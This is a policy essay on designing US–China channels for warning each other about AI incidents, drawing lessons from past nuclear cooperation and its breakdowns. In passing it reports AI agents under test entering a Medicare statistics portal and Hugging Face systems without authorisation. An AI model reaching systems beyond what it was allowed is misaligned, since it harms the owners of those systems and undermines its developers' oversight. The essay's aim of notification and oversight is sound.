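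The government trigger is the easiest to apply, though it would miss an attack on a private bank or power company. A better rule might combine all three. Developers would tell their own government about any unauthorised access, and that government would send the partner's technical staff a weekly list of minor foreign cases. Access to a government system or critical infrastructure would require an immediate warning, even if it caused no harm. Serious harm, or any sign that it was imminent, would also bring in senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

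None of this would have given China much information in 2026. The known victims of the OpenAI incidents were American and Australian, and a bilateral channel would normally cover only incidents that affect one of its two members. The governments could also agree to share a short summary of serious incidents elsewhere, because agents that got into an Australian portal in June could have reached a Chinese one in July. For a similar reason, the Early Notification Convention includes countries that *may* be affected.

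### When the clock starts

In the Medicare case, notice came on 10 September, 84 days after the access on 18 June. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of access would have set a deadline of 19 June, but a company can't report access it hasn't discovered. Counting the 24 hours from discovery would be fairer, but it would reward companies that don't look very hard.

A fast warning channel achieves little when discovery is slow, as the Hugging Face case shows. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A 24-hour rule starting from that discovery would have required a warning by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. In Anthropic's case, the first tests were in April and the public disclosure came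 on 30 July, 91 to 120 days later. An agreement could have required earlier notice only if Anthropic knew about the incident before 30 July.

| Case | Access began | Notice or disclosure | Latest notice under a 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, by the victim | 21 July |
| Medicare | 18 June | 10 September | One day after OpenAI discovered the access |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 30 July | One day after Anthropic discovered the access |

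It would also help to require developers to keep records of what their agents do online and review them within a fixed time, perhaps a week. If OpenAI had reviewed the Medicare run within seven days and reported it a day later, Australia would have heard by 26 June, 76 days sooner than it did.

Second, a government whose network is under attack should have the right to send its partner a description of the traffic and ask whether any of the partner's companies recognise it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack at least four days before the developer did. The 1971 agreement allowed such requests for information about unexplained nuclear incidents. For AI, the partner would need a list of people it could call at each large developer, including at weekends.

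### What the first message should contain

The people on duty need to send a useful warning before they understand what happened. The Early Notification Convention handles this by asking for basic facts at once and updates later. An AI form could start with five facts:

- when the access began and whether it has stopped
- which addresses, organisations or types of system the agents reached
- whether the developer intended the access
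- what the receiver can block or disconnect now
- who will answer questions, and when the next update will come

In the Medicare case, the sender could have reported that an AI system under test had entered closed parts of the statistics portal on 18 June without being told to, and that the developer had saved the records. Australia could have started its own investigation from that information, without knowing the model's name, its training method or the exact steps it had taken. If a flaw in the portal had let the model in, the sender should have described it separately, and only to whoever could fix it, because a description sent to a whole ministry could help another attacker.

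Technical staff should handle these messages. Triolo suggests they could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. The institutes have the expertise, but they would need night shifts and the authority to contact senior officials. The American risk reduction centre already has both, so it could receive messages and call an expert at the institute. Whoever does the job should send routine test messages, as the hotline's operators did, and occasionally rehearse a full incident to check that a warning reaches the equivalent of the Russian radar crew.

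### Why a true warning might not persuade anyone

Suppose AI agents from one country get into the other's power grid, and the first government says it was an accident. A government planning an attack would also have reason to say that. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche doubts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that either government could currently assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He also argues that the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond to an incident.

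A calculation shows which warnings would help. Suppose the receiver thinks at first that there is a 20% chance of a deliberate attack. An honest government would send a bare denial after 90% of accidents, and an attacker would send one in 60% of attacks. After receiving the denial, the receiver should put the chance of an attack at

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 14%.

That is hardly lower than before. Now suppose the message also lists the addresses the agents are using and explains how to block them. An honest government might send this in 80% of accidents, but an attacker would do so in perhaps 5% of attacks because sharing those details would ruin the operation. The chance of an attack then falls to about 1.5%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a warning should contain information an attacker would not want to reveal.

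A government is also more believable if it reports an intrusion before the victim notices than if it explains the intrusion after getting caught. This is another reason to warn about access without waiting for harm.

Such evidence works less well for incidents that are partly deliberate. Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from intentional attacks using AI, but a government might authorise agents to spy on one network and then lose control of them on another. The government would be reluctant to explain the accident because it would have to admit to the spying. It could still use the channel to send technical instructions for stopping the agents without explaining why they were there.

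Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and a receiver that has disconnected a hospital because of a false alarm will be slower to act next time. Each message should therefore give the sender's level of confidence and keep the facts separate from the recommended response. A 5% chance of an intrusion may justify checking a network's records, which takes little effort, but disconnecting a hospital requires much stronger evidence. The sender should also have to correct or withdraw a mistaken warning.

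### Fault, capability and what the receiver may do

Governments and companies also have selfish reasons to stay silent. Suppose an incident would do 100 units of harm to another country, and a warning would prevent all of it. Sending the warning would embarrass the sender, which it counts as 10 units of harm to itself, and it cares only a fifth as much about the other country's losses as about its own. It will warn only if the probability of a real incident, p, satisfies p × 0.2 × 100 > 10, or p > 50%. If the agreement reduces the embarrassment to 2 units, the sender will warn whenever p is above 10%.

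One way to reduce the sender's risk is a clause stating that a warning doesn't admit legal responsibility. The receiver could also promise not to quote a warning in public or impose sanctions because of it for a set period, such as 90 days. The receiver should remain free to act on evidence it collects itself. Otherwise, an attacker could escape the consequences by sending a quick warning. A clause on legal responsibility can't stop private victims from suing a company unless national law also protects the report.

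Capability is harder to hide, because a rival who learns that an agent has broken into a well-defended network can infer roughly what the developer's models can do. The sender can withhold the method and describe the effects without saying whether the model was public or unreleased. The routine weekly list also helps a little, because one more entry attracts less attention than the only message of the year. But a government with an unusually capable model may value secrecy above its partner's safety, so the partner should expect some incidents to go unreported. EconoTimes reports that Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hold it back.

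The country that receives a warning will want to use it widely, even if the sender wants it kept quiet. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. The Early Notification Convention lets countries use what they receive without restriction unless the sender marks it confidential. That is a sensible default for AI, but the receiver should always be allowed to tell the owner of an affected system what to block, even if the sender objects. If Chinese officials warned the US government about AI agents inside an American hospital, the government would have to tell the hospital within the hour, even if it never disclosed which country sent the warning.

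## Keeping cooperation going when politics turn

An incident channel matters most when two governments distrust each other, which is also when one of them is most likely to close it. In August 2022 China suspended a military hotline with the United States and regular talks on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. American exchanges with Chinese and Russian nuclear experts broke down for other reasons, so a measure that protects an exchange against one kind of breakdown may be useless against another.

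### Four breakdowns

The US–China laboratory programme ended because of a congressional inquiry. In 1998 a House of Representatives committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox started investigating whether two American satellite companies had given China sensitive rocket technology. That October it extended the inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American warhead for submarine missiles. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American warheads.

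In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and within days the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The newspaper later admitted that it hadn't been sceptical enough of its government sources.

An official panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and had probably used it to improve its own designs rather than copy American ones. But Hecker points out that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. The panel also recommended assessing the laboratory contacts separately, noting their potential value for safety. Congress and government agencies discouraged the contacts anyway, and China then cut off contact with the American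 laboratories.

An attempt to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to offer renewed cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the letter to state that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both countries. Brooks could get other American officials to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian insisted on both, because many people in China had believed the Cox Report and concluded that their famous weapons scientists were thieves. The laboratories have never resumed the programme.

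According to Hecker, Chinese weapons scientists had worked with Russian weapons laboratories since the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020, so the break didn't isolate them. But the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese weapons programme.

US–Russian work on nuclear security declined more slowly. The two governments extended their warhead safety agreement in 2000 but let it expire in 2005. Pregenzer (2011) writes in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* that a joint project on monitoring warheads ended around December 2008, just before a planned test of the complete system. A broader agreement, which had covered most American help with securing Russian weapons and nuclear material, expired in 2013. Its replacement left out Russia's defence ministry, so joint work on protecting warheads stopped.

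The 2014 conflict over Ukraine made matters worse. The United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy and science, which Russia wanted, but hoped Russia would continue the security work, which the United States wanted. According to the Stanley Foundation, most of the remaining contracts included no work after 2014, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, indicated it wouldn't sign new ones.

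American–Chinese cooperation on civil nuclear power lasted longer. In 2015 Bill Gates's reactor company, TerraPower, agreed to build its first reactor in China with a Chinese state company. New American export restrictions ended the project in 2018. Yanliang Pan, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*, attributes the restrictions to fears of theft and military use, and to a new American view of China as a great-power rival.

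| Exchange | Loss of trust | Loss of domestic support | Loss of funding | Use as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories, US–China, 1999 | Yes, on both sides | Yes, in Congress | No sign | No sign |
| Nuclear security, US–Russia, 2005–2014 | Yes, increasingly | Yes, among Russian leaders | Contracts ran out, but Russia declined new ones | Partly, by the United States over Ukraine |
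| Civil nuclear projects, US–China, 2018 | Yes, over theft and military use | Yes, in the American administration | No sign | No clear sign |
| Military channels, US–China, 2022 | No sign that the talks caused it | No sign | No sign | Yes, by China over Taiwan |

These entries are judgements and the causes overlap, but lack of money doesn't seem to have ended any of the four by itself. Suspensions used as leverage were the easiest to reverse, since a government can resume talks without admitting a mistake. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which cites the South China Morning Post, reports that the talks on safety at sea resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since. The hotline recovered less well. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes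 contact as limited.

### The military talks of November 2026

The US and Chinese militaries met twice in November 2026. On 2 and 3 November, officials discussed crisis communication in Washington. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), says they agreed that practical communication measures are important, but names none. In September the two governments had promised to speed up and complete a memorandum on the subject, but neither announced in November that it was finished.

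The Shanghai talks later that month were more specific. The American team included representatives of the Pacific Fleet, the Air Force and the Coast Guard, whose crews encounter Chinese ships and aircraft. Reviewing how crews had followed existing rules was also easier than writing new ones.

Both meetings depended on good relations between the leaders. China's navy said the Shanghai talks were meant to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) reports similar language from the defence ministry about the Washington meeting. At a summit with the American and Russian leaders in the week of the Shanghai talks, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms, Global Times (2026) reported. That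 is encouraging, but China has yet to show that it will keep talking through another dispute over Taiwan.

### What survived, and what it produced

After the Cox Report, American and Chinese specialists could still work together on civilian nuclear security. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, Hecker reports. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security centre near Beijing, with test facilities based largely on those at Sandia. The centre opened in 2016 and trains people from China and the wider region.

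A Chinese agency runs the centre, so the centre could keep operating after official American engagement stopped. But Americans couldn't learn from it how China protects its warheads. Hecker writes in one passage that Chinese weapons sites benefited through their civilian colleagues, but in another that Americans aren't sure how much the sites adopted. The second is safer to rely on, because the Americans had lost direct contact with those sites.

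*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops that Stanford University held in Beijing with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2019. The main Chinese partner was a research centre within the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. The academy had stopped working directly with American government laboratories, but it could work with a university, and experts from Sandia, one of those laboratories, also took part.

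The organisers avoided most objections about technology transfer by analysing threats rather than equipment. In August 2016, participants invented ways for terrorists to obtain radioactive material and spread it in a fictional city. In December 2017, participants chose among sets of radiation detectors and judged how well each would stop some of those attacks. Nobody had to explain how to build a detector or describe the defences of a real city. AI specialists could run a similar exercise about AI agents that hack into hospital computers in a fictional country.

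The later workshops turned to North Korea, where Hecker had visited nuclear sites that his Chinese colleagues hadn't been allowed to see. The Chinese experts could compare what he had seen with the early years of their own programme. These discussions helped both sides assess North Korea's abilities but had little influence on policy. Hecker briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's and says his assessments had little impact.

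Brandt and Hecker, who ran the programme, acknowledge that its success is hard to measure. As signs of success, they cite strong attendance and Chinese colleagues who found new administrative routes to continue when official policy seemed to block them. Brandt and Hecker aren't neutral judges, but the second sign is fairly persuasive because it required effort from the Chinese side. Events other than politics can also interrupt an exchange that depends on travel. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the workshops in 2020.

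The unofficial dialogue that met at the Beijing centre in July 2026 had similar strengths and limits. It has met several times since 2018. At the July meeting, participants discussed using AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites, the security of new types of reactor, and stronger norms against attacks on civilian nuclear facilities. NTI, one of the hosts, says they identified next steps and opportunities for the two governments, but reports no commitment from either.

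In 2020 Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, reviewed several unofficial nuclear dialogues with China and reached a similar conclusion. According to Hecker's summary, the talks helped each side understand the other's terms and military doctrines but didn't lead to lasting policy changes or reduce mistrust much.

### How fast each side discovers cheating

The earlier model of the sharing dilemma assumed that each side discovers cheating after one round. Suppose that discovery takes k rounds instead, with the same payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 after a breakdown, and the same weight δ on the next round. A cheater gets 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

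5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

A temporary suspension of cooperation can deter cheating. The last column below shows the shortest suspension that would work if δ is 0.9 and both sides cooperate again afterwards.

| Rounds until discovery (k) | Minimum δ if the breakdown is permanent | Shortest suspension that deters cheating |
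|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 rounds |
| 4 | 0.84 | 8 rounds |

Discovering cheating faster allows less patient governments to cooperate and lets partners punish cheating without suspending the exchange for years. If AI testers exchange code and logs every month, a false score may come to light within a round or two, whereas a cheater might benefit for much longer if they exchange only a yearly summary.

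A government that expects a political quarrel has more reason to cheat before it arrives. Suppose a government puts a weight of 0.95 on the next round but sees only a 90% chance that the exchange will survive until then. Its effective weight is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, which is just enough to make honesty the better strategy when cheating takes four rounds to discover. If the chance of survival drops to 80%, the effective weight is 0.76, and honesty is the better strategy only when discovery takes two rounds or fewer.

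The model leaves out much of what ended the real exchanges. In the model, both sides eventually agree on who cheated. In 1999 an official panel confirmed Chinese spying, but nobody showed that the secrets had leaked through the laboratory programme. If an accusation ends cooperation permanently, a false one does as much damage as a true one. With a 5% chance of a false accusation each year, an honest exchange has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, which is another argument for short suspensions.

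The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a legislature can end an exchange that the executive values. Hecker thinks this could happen again, because a recent congressional report accusing the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research reminds him of the Cox Report.

Payoffs also change. A partner that catches up has less to learn, and a new AI capability could suddenly make cheating more tempting. The model also doesn't explain why General Qian refused to resume cooperation until the other side repaired his reputation.

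### Choices that might help an exchange survive

**A fixed renewal date** gives governments a regular chance to correct terms that one of them dislikes. The 2013 replacement agreement with Russia had liability and tax terms that Russia found less offensive, and it gave some earlier work its first explicit legal basis. But the renewal also left out warhead security, and negotiating the new access rules and contracts caused months of delay. A safer design would let existing work continue during renegotiation and require governments to give notice before stopping. The Shanghai talks offer a lighter form of renewal, since participants can agree on the next year's agenda at the end of each annual session.

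**A separate budget** can protect an exchange from disputes over annual spending. Stanford's workshops continued after a US defence grant ended in 2016 because American foundations had supported them throughout. The source of the money also matters. The United States paid for much of the security work in Russia and often insisted on visiting sites to see what it had bought, which Russian officials never liked. Each country should ideally pay for its own staff and equipment, as long as both can afford it. Some experts at the Stanley Foundation's conference doubted that other countries would spend as much as the United States wanted, so equal payment might mean a smaller project.

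Long-serving staff can maintain relationships through a bad period. Hu Side, who led China's weapons academy in the 1990s, helped Stanford two decades later, but the American laboratories lost their strongest supporter in the Energy Department when Charles Curtis left in 1997. People who stay also remember insults, as Qian did. An exchange probably needs a few long-serving technical staff and some senior officials who have no personal stake in its history.

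**Small early results** help technical staff decide what to try next. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to protect and account for nuclear material. This good start didn't protect the programme from Congress a year later. The partners could have signed a short statement that the demonstration was lawful and useful to both countries, and Brooks might then have quoted it when Qian demanded those words. AI partners should write such statements while relations are good.

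**Separation from other disputes** worked for the Stanford programme, which had little that either government could use as leverage, but failed for the military talks, even though their purpose was to prevent accidents. The Russian experience also suggests that a narrow exchange may fail if only one side values it. Some experts at the conference therefore wanted to put nuclear security back into a broader package with energy and science. For AI, both governments could agree that in a dispute they would suspend workshops before the incident channel. A determined government could still break that agreement, but doing so would be embarrassing.

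**Quiet work** lets experts talk without making every meeting a test of national pride. In 1994 the physicist Yang Fujia advised Hecker to visit either as a scientist and deal directly with the weapons academy, or as an official and go through the government, with "no mixing" of the two. The US government instead put the programme under a group from six agencies. The scientists lost some of their ties with Chinese weapons researchers because of the closer supervision, which also didn't protect the programme in 1999.

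When few people know what an exchange has achieved, few will defend it against an accusation of spying. Participants at the Stanley Foundation's conference disagreed about whether US–Russian work could still "fly below the radar" of political leaders. The public may support cooperation on AI. NTI reports that in a poll it helped commission, 85% of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks, though that support might not survive a spying scandal. The best compromise is probably to publish the purpose, budget and general results, keep technical details confidential, and brief sceptical legislators before a crisis.

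### When companies own the technology

Because companies hold most of the leading AI models, some of these choices are harder for governments to copy than others.

| Design choice | How far it depends on government control |
|---|---|
| Fixed renewal date | Partly: governments can bind themselves, but companies need a separate agreement with its own notice period |
| Own budget | Little for government testers and an incident desk, a lot for access to closed models |
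| Standing staff | Little for government institutes, a lot for engineers whom companies employ |
| Small early results | Little, if the partners start with public models or a blank incident form |
| Separation from other disputes | Little: it depends on what governments choose to link |
| Quiet work | A lot: companies have their own reasons to publicise or stop an exchange |
| Public support | Little |

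Private ownership doesn't protect an exchange from politics. US government restrictions ended TerraPower's project in China. A company can also withdraw while both governments still want to continue, so partners should plan a reduced version of the exchange that needs no company's consent. Government testers could keep comparing results on models that anyone can download, and the duty officers could keep sending each other test messages.
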